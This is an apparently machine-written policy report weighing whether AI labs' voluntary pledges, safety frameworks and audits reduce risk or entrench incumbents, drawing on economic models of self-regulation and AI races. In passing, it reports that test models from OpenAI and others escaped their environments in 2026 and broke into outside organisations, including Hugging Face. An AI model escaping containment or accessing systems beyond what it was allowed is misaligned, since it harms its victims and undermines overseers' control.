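# Whether AI labs' self-regulation, audits and voluntary commitments reduce risk or entrench incumbents

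## Pledges, safety frameworks and audits: what they are and what is in dispute

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments that they will test and safeguard their models, written their own policies on dangerous capabilities, and begun to let outsiders check some of this work. For most of that time, no law required any of it. People disagree about whether these measures make harm less likely, and whether they protect the companies that adopt them from new rivals or stricter laws.

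### A pledge, a framework and an audit

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. In July 2023, seven companies made a set of these promises to the White House. One was to do red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to look for weaknesses in a system. According to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies agreed that both their own staff and outsiders would do this testing, and that it would cover biological and cyber risks.

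A safety framework is a written policy in which a company names dangerous capabilities and commits to what it will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023 and that the first company piloted a framework that September. The company was Anthropic, and one threshold in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was a model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic was to tighten its protection against theft and its safeguards on use before deploying such a model. It wrote the threshold itself and decided whether a model had crossed it. It could also rewrite the policy, and later did.

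In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. Few inquiries clearly fit this definition. The best-known outside inquiry of 2026 followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR examined the agents' messages and reasoning and published its account in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR was an outside body with access to non-public material, but its inquiry fell short of an audit, strictly defined, because it reconstructed a single event and did not measure OpenAI's practices against a written standard.

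### From the 2023 pledges to the frameworks

The seven signatories of July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Besides red teaming, they promised to

- share information about risks and work on common standards;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
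- publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These eight promises differ considerably in how much they required of companies. A company that has spent heavily on a model already has strong commercial reasons to protect it from theft, and the last promise is closer to a business plan than to a restraint. Red teaming by outsiders and public reports on a model's limitations cost companies more and can embarrass them.

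The July commitments were also narrow in scope. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that where a promise mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, then the leading models on the market. For the further group of companies that joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model the signing company itself has produced. A company well behind the leaders therefore took on duties for its next model even if that model would trail the frontier, which the July wording would not have required. Because the commitments carried no penalty, the difference probably burdened no company much, but it is an early example of terms that applied more broadly to followers than to leaders.

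Both groups' 2023 pledges were written to last until binding regulations (rules backed by law, with a penalty for breach) covering substantially the same issues came into force. The pledges had no enforcement terms of their own. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, could enforce them indirectly, because it can act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deceptive before.

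In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, according to a news report on Nordot, and agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. The Seoul text went further than the White House one by including a condition for stopping, which each company was to set for itself. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) quotes the central clause, under which each company had to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable and promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By March 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework.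 Scoring studies assess how well those frameworks match the promises.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. That summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models being tested had reached systems outside their test environments.

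The document is about 300 words long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including the heading on the signed page, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Its main content is four layers of "controls and audits". The first version had no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December 2026. CNA (2026) reports these dates from the White House's statement, with SpaceX in xAI's place.

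| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it is to do by when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
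| Internal team | Empower a team to ensure that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Partner with an independent outside body that assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Designate an independent committee of directors to oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

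The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reads this as stopping short of support for immediate legislation. The signatories added that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. The 2023 pledge was meant to last until regulation arrived, while the 2026 one treats regulation as a possibility and gives no date for it.

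The agreement lists no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* notes, and companies need not publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. It contains no list of approved auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that there is also no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company picks its own assessor. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". The FTC's power over deceptive promises presumably covers this one too, but it is hard to prove deception when a company misses a date it said only that it "will aim" to meet.

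Two features of the wording perhaps matter more than the missing penalties. First, none of the four layers has a counterpart to the Seoul clause on stopping. A company has to monitor, report and remedy, but it has not promised to refrain from building or releasing a model at any level of risk. Second, the auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended" by the company, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. A demanding standard to audit against would fix this, but under the December timetable the companies hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that there is no date for completing an audit.

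### Two questions that people tend to merge

Reactions to the Accord ranged from satisfaction to contempt. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, saw companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who had just signed, called it only "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step. According to The News International, Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders.

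AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage* makes the sharpest attack. It argues that the Accord changes nothing, because every signatory already runs safety teams, commissions outside evaluations and has board oversight. It also argues that if Congress later turns the four layers into law, the signatories will have written the rules and will already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) will have to build the whole apparatus from scratch. That would be entrenchment, a lasting advantage to established firms because entry or competition has become harder.

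A measure can reduce risk, entrench large firms, do both or do neither, so evidence about one effect does not settle the other. An outside audit, for example, might find a hole in a test environment that the company then closes, at a price a small laboratory could also afford. Harm would fall and nobody would gain a lasting advantage. If the same audit cost several million dollars and large customers began to insist on it, the public would still be safer, but the small laboratory would lose its market. The auditor might instead certify weak controls and customers might insist on the certificate anyway, which is the outcome that critics of the Accord fear. Or the auditor might file a report that nobody reads, and neither safety nor competition would change.

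The charge has two versions, which are in tension. AI Central's version holds only if the Accord becomes law, because until then it places no burden on companies that have not signed. Other critics suspect companies of acting voluntarily to prevent or weaken a law. One agreement can hardly both become a law and prevent that same law, though it could help block a strict law and later serve as the model for a mild one.

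### Compared with what?

Whether self-regulation reduces risk and whether it entrenches incumbents both depend on what would have happened without it. The alternative could have been no rule at all or a binding rule. Binding rules are no longer hypothetical. Crowell & Moring mentions safety audits required in Illinois, a Californian process for validating AI auditors, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that has much in common with the Accord.

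Whether a pledge reduces risk depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier models cause ten serious break-ins a year with no rules, eight under a pledge and five under a binding law. The pledge prevents two break-ins compared with no rules, but allows three more than the law would. Usually nobody knows whether the law would have passed, so let *p* be its probability without the pledge. The expected number of break-ins without the pledge is then 10 − 5*p*. If the pledge prevents the law from passing, the number with the pledge is 8, so the pledge does better only when *p* is below 0.4. If the pledge leaves the chance of a law unchanged or raises it, then on these figures it never does worse. Two people can therefore agree on everything the pledge does inside the companies and still disagree about whether it was good, because they disagree about how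 likely the law was or how the pledge affected its chances.

Whether an audit seems to entrench incumbents also depends on what it is compared with. A costly audit that customers demand looks like a barrier to new firms when the alternative is no rule, but it may look lenient when the alternative is a law requiring the same audit of every firm, since a newcomer can at least try to sell without the voluntary one.

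### Paperwork, conduct and harm

Evidence on the first question comes in three grades, each harder to establish than the one before and none guaranteeing the next. The first is that a company put in place the documents and posts it promised, such as a framework, a committee or a contract with an auditor. The second is that it changed its conduct, for instance by delaying a release or rebuilding a test environment after a bad finding. The third is that the measure reduced harm, such as the number of break-ins or people hurt. Meeting any milestone agreed on 3 December would be evidence of the first grade only. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", and dates do make it possible to catch a company that has done nothing. But all six companies could form the team, hire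 the auditor, adopt the standards and hold the meeting without changing how they train or release their models.

Harm is the hardest to measure, partly because incidents can go undetected. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during the summer of 2026 never noticed, PYMNTS reports. Better monitoring would have found more such cases, so a successful safety measure can at first raise the number of recorded incidents. Most of the leading American developers have also signed the same pledges, which leaves no obvious control group. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all promised in 2023 to test their models for cyber risks, and the incidents they disclosed three years later happened during testing. Those incidents are evidence that the pledge was not enough, but they do not settle what it achieved, because the models of 2026 could do far more than those of 2023 and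 nobody can observe the same companies without the promise. Researchers have mostly studied what they can observe, which is documents and, less often, decisions.

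## What economic models say about self-regulation under the threat of law

Economists can model the alternative that nobody gets to observe. They first did this for pollution. By the 1990s governments were signing agreements with industrial firms instead of passing laws, and economists built small models in which a firm, a regulator and sometimes the public each pursue their own interests. These models center on the threat of law, meaning the chance, as the firm sees it, that a binding rule will follow if it does nothing. Economists can use them to find the conditions under which a voluntary measure would be better than waiting for a law, but not to learn how a real company behaved.

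### A bargain with a law in the background

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a negotiation over a level of precaution between a regulator and a firm, or an industry that acts as one. If they agree, the firm adopts that level and no law follows. Otherwise, with some probability, the legislature passes a law that sets its own level. Both sides know that probability and the costs, so each compares the offer with the uncertain outcome of refusing it.

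In an invented example, precaution of level *a* costs a firm *a*², so each extra step costs more than the last. A law requiring *a* = 10, which would cost the firm 100, passes with probability *p*. If the firm refuses to deal, it expects to pay 100*p*, so it will accept any voluntary level *v* with *v*² no greater than 100*p*. The regulator values only precaution, in proportion to its amount. Waiting for the law yields an average precaution level of 10*p*, so the regulator will accept any *v* of at least 10*p*.

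| Probability of the law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.49 |

Some deal is always possible here because each extra unit of precaution costs the firm more than the last. At *p* = 0.5, a certain level of 5 costs the firm 25, while an even chance of 0 or 10 gives the same average precaution but costs 50 on average. The two sides can share that saving, and the split depends on their bargaining power. If the firm can make one final offer, it offers 5 and the public gains nothing over waiting, but if the regulator makes the final offer, the public gets 7.07.

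In this example the agreement never requires as much precaution as the law would, but it can in Segerson and Miceli's model, because a firm that chooses its own methods may achieve the same precaution at lower cost. If choosing its own methods halves the firm's costs, the firm will accept a precaution level of up to 10 at *p* = 0.5. The model also lets the regulator offer the firm a subsidy for agreeing. Segerson and Miceli conclude that agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on who has the bargaining power, how strong the threat of law is and how costly it is to raise public money.

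The regulator's best choice also depends heavily on how much benefit partial precaution brings. If the first steps bring most of the benefit, so that benefits rise with the square root of precaution, the regulator should accept as little as 2.5 at *p* = 0.5. If precaution below 8 protects no one, the regulator should refuse every offer and leave the matter to the legislature, because the firm will not go above 7.07 at the same *p*.

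The firm may also be able to lower *p*, the chance of a law, by lobbying. If lobbying cuts *p* from 0.5 to 0.25, the range of possible deals drops from 5–7.07 to 2.5–5. An agreement may therefore look generous only because lobbying has already weakened the threat.

### Doing just enough to keep the public at home

In the forestalling model of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms do not negotiate with a regulator. They first choose how much to clean up. Consumers observe this and decide whether to pay the cost of organising politically. If they do, both sides lobby and the outcome is a binding rule. If they don't, the voluntary level of cleanup stands.

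The firms therefore look for the smallest voluntary effort that makes a campaign not worth its cost. Suppose a campaign would certainly win a law worth 10 to the public, and organising it costs 4. A voluntary effort worth 6 is then enough to prevent the campaign, because the public nets 6 either way. With the cost function above, the firm pays 36 instead of 100. If organising costs 9, a voluntary effort worth 1 is enough.

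The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. In ordinary entry deterrence, an established firm keeps a rival out by making entry less profitable, whereas voluntary precautions improve the public's position even if it campaigns for a law, because they stay in place. People who still choose not to campaign must therefore be at least as well off as if they had campaigned without the precautions. This reasoning fails if the firm's early efforts weaken the public's political position, for instance by persuading legislators that the problem is already solved.

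Money saved on campaigning also counts as a benefit in this result. In the example where campaigning costs 9, precaution falls from 10 to 1, yet the public is no worse off because it keeps the 9 it would have spent. Anyone who would have enjoyed the law's protection without paying for the campaign, such as people abroad, loses nine-tenths of that protection. So the Pareto claim can hold even if risk rises a lot.

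Maxwell and his co-authors also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms cut releases more where membership was higher. This supports the idea that firms respond to political pressure, although places with many conservationists may also have choosier customers and more hostile neighbours, which could also explain the cuts. The result does not show whether the cuts prevented a stricter law.

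### Once the threat has passed

Both models assume that the firm keeps its agreement. Suppose it agrees to a precaution level of 6 when *p* is 0.5, the legislature drops its bill, and the chance of a new one falls to 0.1. The firm would now rather face that chance than spend more than 10 on precaution, so it cuts the level to 3.16. The public would have done better to wait, since waiting was worth 5.

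A regulator who expects this should discount the offer. If the firm keeps its whole promise with probability *q* and otherwise abandons it, a promise of 6 beats waiting only when *q* is above 0.83. Even the firm's best offer, 7.07, requires *q* above 0.71. The regulator would lose less by keeping the threat in place, for example with a law that takes effect automatically if the firm lapses.

How easily a firm can back out depends on what it promised. A factory that has installed a filter has little to gain from tearing it out. An AI company can easily reassign a safety team or amend a safety framework, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is less likely to undo an expensive upgrade to its data centres' security, so the forestalling model fits such upgrades much better than it fits frameworks.

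Some voluntary agreements never had a serious threat of law behind them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers schemes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching certain goals. Earlier work had treated these schemes as a cheap and superior alternative to clumsy regulation. Lyon's more general model allows that governments may instead use them as a weak tool because political opposition has ruled out a tax. If no law was coming, the agreement achieved little, but it also did little to forestall legislation.

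### Rivals who do not sign

When several firms face the same threat of regulation, each would prefer that the others do the work of avoiding it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry with a joint target for cutting emissions and a tax on emissions if it missed. Firms outside the agreement also escape the tax if the others meet the target. The paper found that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part, because a firm may accept an unfair share of the work if the alternative is a tax it would also have to pay. Without the threat of the tax, these firms would have no reason to make up for those that don't sign.

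Competition to build the most powerful AI also discourages restraint, because a careful firm may lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

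Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and enmity *e* both at 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five still run a 60% risk.

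In the same set-up, with μ and *e* at 1, if one of two teams pledges complete safety and its rival stays at a safety level of 0.5, the pledging team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. If the rival believes the pledge and adjusts, it can take fewer risks and still stay ahead, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82 and the chance of disaster drops to about 12%. The rival still wins two times in three. But the first team would then gain by lowering its own safety level to about 0.7, and a rival that expects this has no reason to believe the pledge.

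Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied what could make developers keep such commitments. In their model, developers compete in pairs over many rounds for a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more than unsafe development, but a developer who chooses the unsafe route may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers copy the strategies that have earned others the most.

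When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the model has three zones. Below a disaster risk of about 33%, two unsafe developers earn more together than two safe ones, because the extra speed outweighs the losses. Above about 78%, safe development prevails without regulation. In between, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe developers keep beating safe ones to the prize, so their strategy spreads. Han and colleagues argue that a regulator who punishes every unsafe developer will do good in the middle zone but stifle worthwhile innovation in the low-risk one. Early in a technology's life, the regulator may not know which zone applies.

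One proposed solution is to punish only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise, with no penalty for those who openly decline to promise. In simulations, this reduced unsafe development at intermediate risk while leaving it common at low risk. It worked whether other developers or an outside institution imposed the punishment.

The result is hopeful, but its conditions are demanding. The most successful strategy in the lower part of the middle zone is to play safe if the other side also commits, play unsafe if it refuses, and punish a partner who cheats. A developer that refuses to sign therefore gains no head start over a signatory using this strategy. Signatories must also be able to see a breach and punish it without slowing themselves down much. In the model, when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then cheated. The White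 House pledges and the Accord give signatories no way to slow down one that cheats.

Han and colleagues also define social benefit as developers' earnings, and a disaster in their model destroys only the earnings of the developer who took the risk. If a disaster also hurts bystanders, unsafe work is good for society in fewer cases, and letting companies opt out looks much less attractive.

### Recent models of the frontier race

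In models from 2025 and 2026, all the competitors share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. A lab that goes faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize and bears only a third of the extra danger it creates. In the model, racing labs use half their computing power this way and get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the chance is still 47%.

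Comparing a rule on safety effort with a rule on speed is more useful for judging an agreement like the Accord. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also race faster, which offsets part of the gain. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in this model it does not slow the race. Labs would not keep a voluntary promise to go at the coordinated pace, because each would gain by speeding up. If only one lab slows down, its rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three roughly equal labs, rivals also slow down a little if the prize is more than three times that amount, and speed up if it is smaller.

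Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The percentages are therefore illustrative, and the model cannot be evidence that labs are racing this hard. The ranking of the policies deserves more attention than the figures.

In both race models, adding competitors usually increases the danger. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If the models are right, a measure that entrenches incumbents by keeping newcomers out could also reduce risk, because it limits the number of competitors. Neither model includes what customers lose when they have fewer suppliers.

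Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without a law. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed indefinitely is no longer stable, but pacing (staying level with safety knowledge) is stable. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A public commitment might help there by changing those expectations, even without a penalty.

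In this model, firms consider only the risk to their own profits, so a danger that falls mostly on outsiders gives them little reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide a new model for some time before releasing it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive only if this delay is short enough. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting progress that rivals cannot yet see.

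Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams and μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everyone knows everyone's, because teams that know the race is close are tempted to cut corners. The results differ because these teams choose a safety level once, so information only shows them how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a breach later, so information also deters breaches. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and can react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better, unless one developer believes it is about to win for good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification slows a race during development but adds instability near the end, when a competitor may try to break away.

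That 2025 model also offers an explanation for why competitors might race at a loss. A disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so its size doesn't affect either one's decision about whether to move first. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use money from the surplus created by the race to fund faster safety research. The scheme wouldn't need a tax because participants would fund it themselves, but they would still have to be persuaded to join.

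### Flexibility needs somebody to check

The strongest argument for voluntary measures in AI is that developers know their own models better than legislators do, and a test written into a statute may be useless two years later. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier version of their model, point to lower compliance and administrative costs when firms can choose their methods. Delmas and Terlaak (2001), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, add that voluntary agreements let regulators protect the environment with less confrontation. In the worked example, if half of what an outdated law requires no longer protects anyone, waiting at *p* = 0.5 is worth 2.5 instead of 5, and the public should accept a much weaker promise.

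One objection is that this argument assumes somebody can check whether firms keep their promises. A firm that promises a level of 6 and does nothing saves 36. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 360 to deter it, more than seven times what the firm expected to pay under the threatened law. A developer's inside knowledge makes it the best placed to write its own rules, but also to hide a breach. Mandatory rules have the same problem, since a required level of 10 is worth little if no inspector can tell whether a firm has met it. But a law can compel a company to open its records, whereas under a voluntary scheme the company decides how much to show.

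Inspectors can measure chimney emissions of many pollutants, and scientists have some idea of how much is too much. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 10 in the example. Precaution in AI combines tests, security, monitoring and decisions not to release, and experts disagree about how much would be enough for AI systems that do not exist yet. Han and colleagues assume that developers recognise unsafe work when they see it, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see how far safety knowledge has come. Real developers may honestly disagree about either, so a company can take a risk it considers reasonable and a rival may think it has broken its promise.

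The forestalling model is weakest when people cannot observe harm, because its reassuring conclusion depends on the public being able to judge what a voluntary measure is worth before deciding whether to campaign. In the earlier example, a campaign costs 4 and would win a law worth 10, a net gain of 6. If people think a company's precautions are worth 6 when they are really worth 3, they don't campaign and end up 3 worse off than if they had. This mistake would be easy to make, since some victims of the 2026 break-ins never noticed them. The worst harms that safety frameworks cover have not happened, so people have no record to judge by.

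## How safety measures could favour large firms, in theory

If a frontier developer pays for a voluntary outside audit and a smaller rival does not, the rival avoids that cost and can charge less. On its face, then, a voluntary pledge helps the companies that don't sign it. It can entrench the signatories only if their rivals end up bearing some of the cost, or if it protects the signatories from something that would have weakened them more.

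### How a promise can become a burden on rivals

A legislature can turn the signatories' practice into a duty for everyone, which is AI Central's worry about the Accord. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the leading companies' practices to become a benchmark for others. An earlier Californian act already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces a newer state law on AI auditors. The companies that form the consensus therefore influence which practices the next company to grow large must address.

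Such duties burden small firms most because much of the cost is fixed. A safety team or an audit costs a similar amount however many customers a company has. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Each would have to raise its prices by that percentage to recover the money, assuming it lost no sales. Cheaper audits for small companies would narrow the gap but might not close it. If they cut the small company's compliance cost to $2 million, it would still pay 2% of its revenue, 20 times the large company's share.

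Even without a law, customers can give large firms an advantage by insisting on an audit. Insurers can do the same, for example by refusing to cover a hospital that uses an unaudited model. Customers would have good reason to insist. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a theoretical market in which firms that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe. They will therefore pay more for a safer model, and the provider invests in safety so it can charge more. But an audit certificate is only a proxy for safety, so a small developer with an equally safe model can lose a contract because it cannot afford the audit.

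Another possibility is a liability shield for audited companies only. Ball proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over their customers' misuse of their models. The first version of California's SB 813 offered broader protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

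An optional shield can favour large firms. Suppose that claims cost every developer 5% of its revenue and that a $20 million certification gives immunity from them. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million to avoid $1 billion in claims. A company with $100 million in revenue would have to pay the same to avoid $5 million, so it would stay uncertified. Relative to revenue, its costs would then be 50 times the large company's, even though certification is voluntary. The committee also argued that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear their own losses, so a shield could both entrench large firms and increase risk.

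The California legislature dropped the liability shield before the bill became law in September 2026. The law does not require developers to get audits, and in a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. An audit can still help a company limit its liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, but this advantage is smaller and much less certain than the shield would have been.

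Incumbents can also gain by writing the technical standard. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) describes how London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have London's dimensions, so only weavers elsewhere had to adapt. An AI standard that required developers to monitor how people use their models would work in a similar way. Companies that run their models on their own servers can do this, but Ball points out that it is often infeasible for developers of open-weight models. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It names startups only in a list of parties to consult "as appropriate", though the state could also invite their engineers to join the groups.

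An agreement among competitors to slow down at first helps companies outside it, which can continue at full speed and catch up. It would entrench its members if a government then held everyone else to the same pace. Even without such a rule, the members may profit, because each can sell its current models for longer and spend less on the next ones. That resembles a cartel more than a barrier to entry, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust law may deter labs even from joint safety research.

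Finally, a pledge can protect incumbents without costing their rivals anything if it prevents a rule that would have constrained the incumbents. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* presents the executives' meeting with Trump in late September 2026, when they signed the Accord, as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. Preventing a law gives large firms an advantage only if the law would have applied mainly to them, as California's framework requirement does. If it would have imposed the same fixed cost on every firm, small firms gain the most from its absence.

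Companies can also try to shift regulation onto other firms. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) cautions that enforcing rules on individual application developers might miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over how the technology develops.

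### When a rule is worth its cost

Most of these measures also impose costs on the incumbent. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why it might accept them. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not take a loss first. It can gain even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs tend to sell less, which lets the firm raise its price or its market share. Salop and Scheffman also note that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

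Their test is whether the market price, at the firm's current level of sales, rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Suppose a new safety requirement adds 0.3 to the cost per unit of an incumbent that sells 100 units. If the price rises by 0.6, the incumbent gains 0.3 on each unit, or 30 in all. If the price rises by only 0.2, it loses 0.1 on each unit, or 10 in all. Both results assume that it still sells 100 units. In the second case it might still gain by selling a different amount, so *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Scheffman and Higgins, describes the test as sufficient but not necessary.

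How much the price rises depends on rivals and customers. If rivals can easily expand or cut back, the price rises by about as much as their cost of producing one more unit does. If customers would leave at any higher price, it doesn't rise at all, and the incumbent gains nothing from its spending.

An annual audit doesn't fit this theory well because its cost is fixed. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with sales. Screening every user's requests is one such cost. An audit fee of $20 million a year doesn't change the cost of serving another customer, so a small rival that stays in business has little immediate reason to raise its prices. The fee helps the incumbent mainly if it makes rivals leave or keeps new ones from entering, which is slower and less certain than an increase in rivals' prices.

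The same distinction limits another of Salop and Scheffman's results, that when entry barriers protect an industry, a measure that raises every member's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits. This requires the cost of an extra unit to rise by more than the average cost, and demand to respond little to price. An audit fee doesn't meet the first condition, because it raises the average cost and leaves the cost of an extra unit unchanged. The result therefore doesn't imply that audit fees would raise profits for the Accord's signatories, even though all of them are large.

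### Who gets the rule they want

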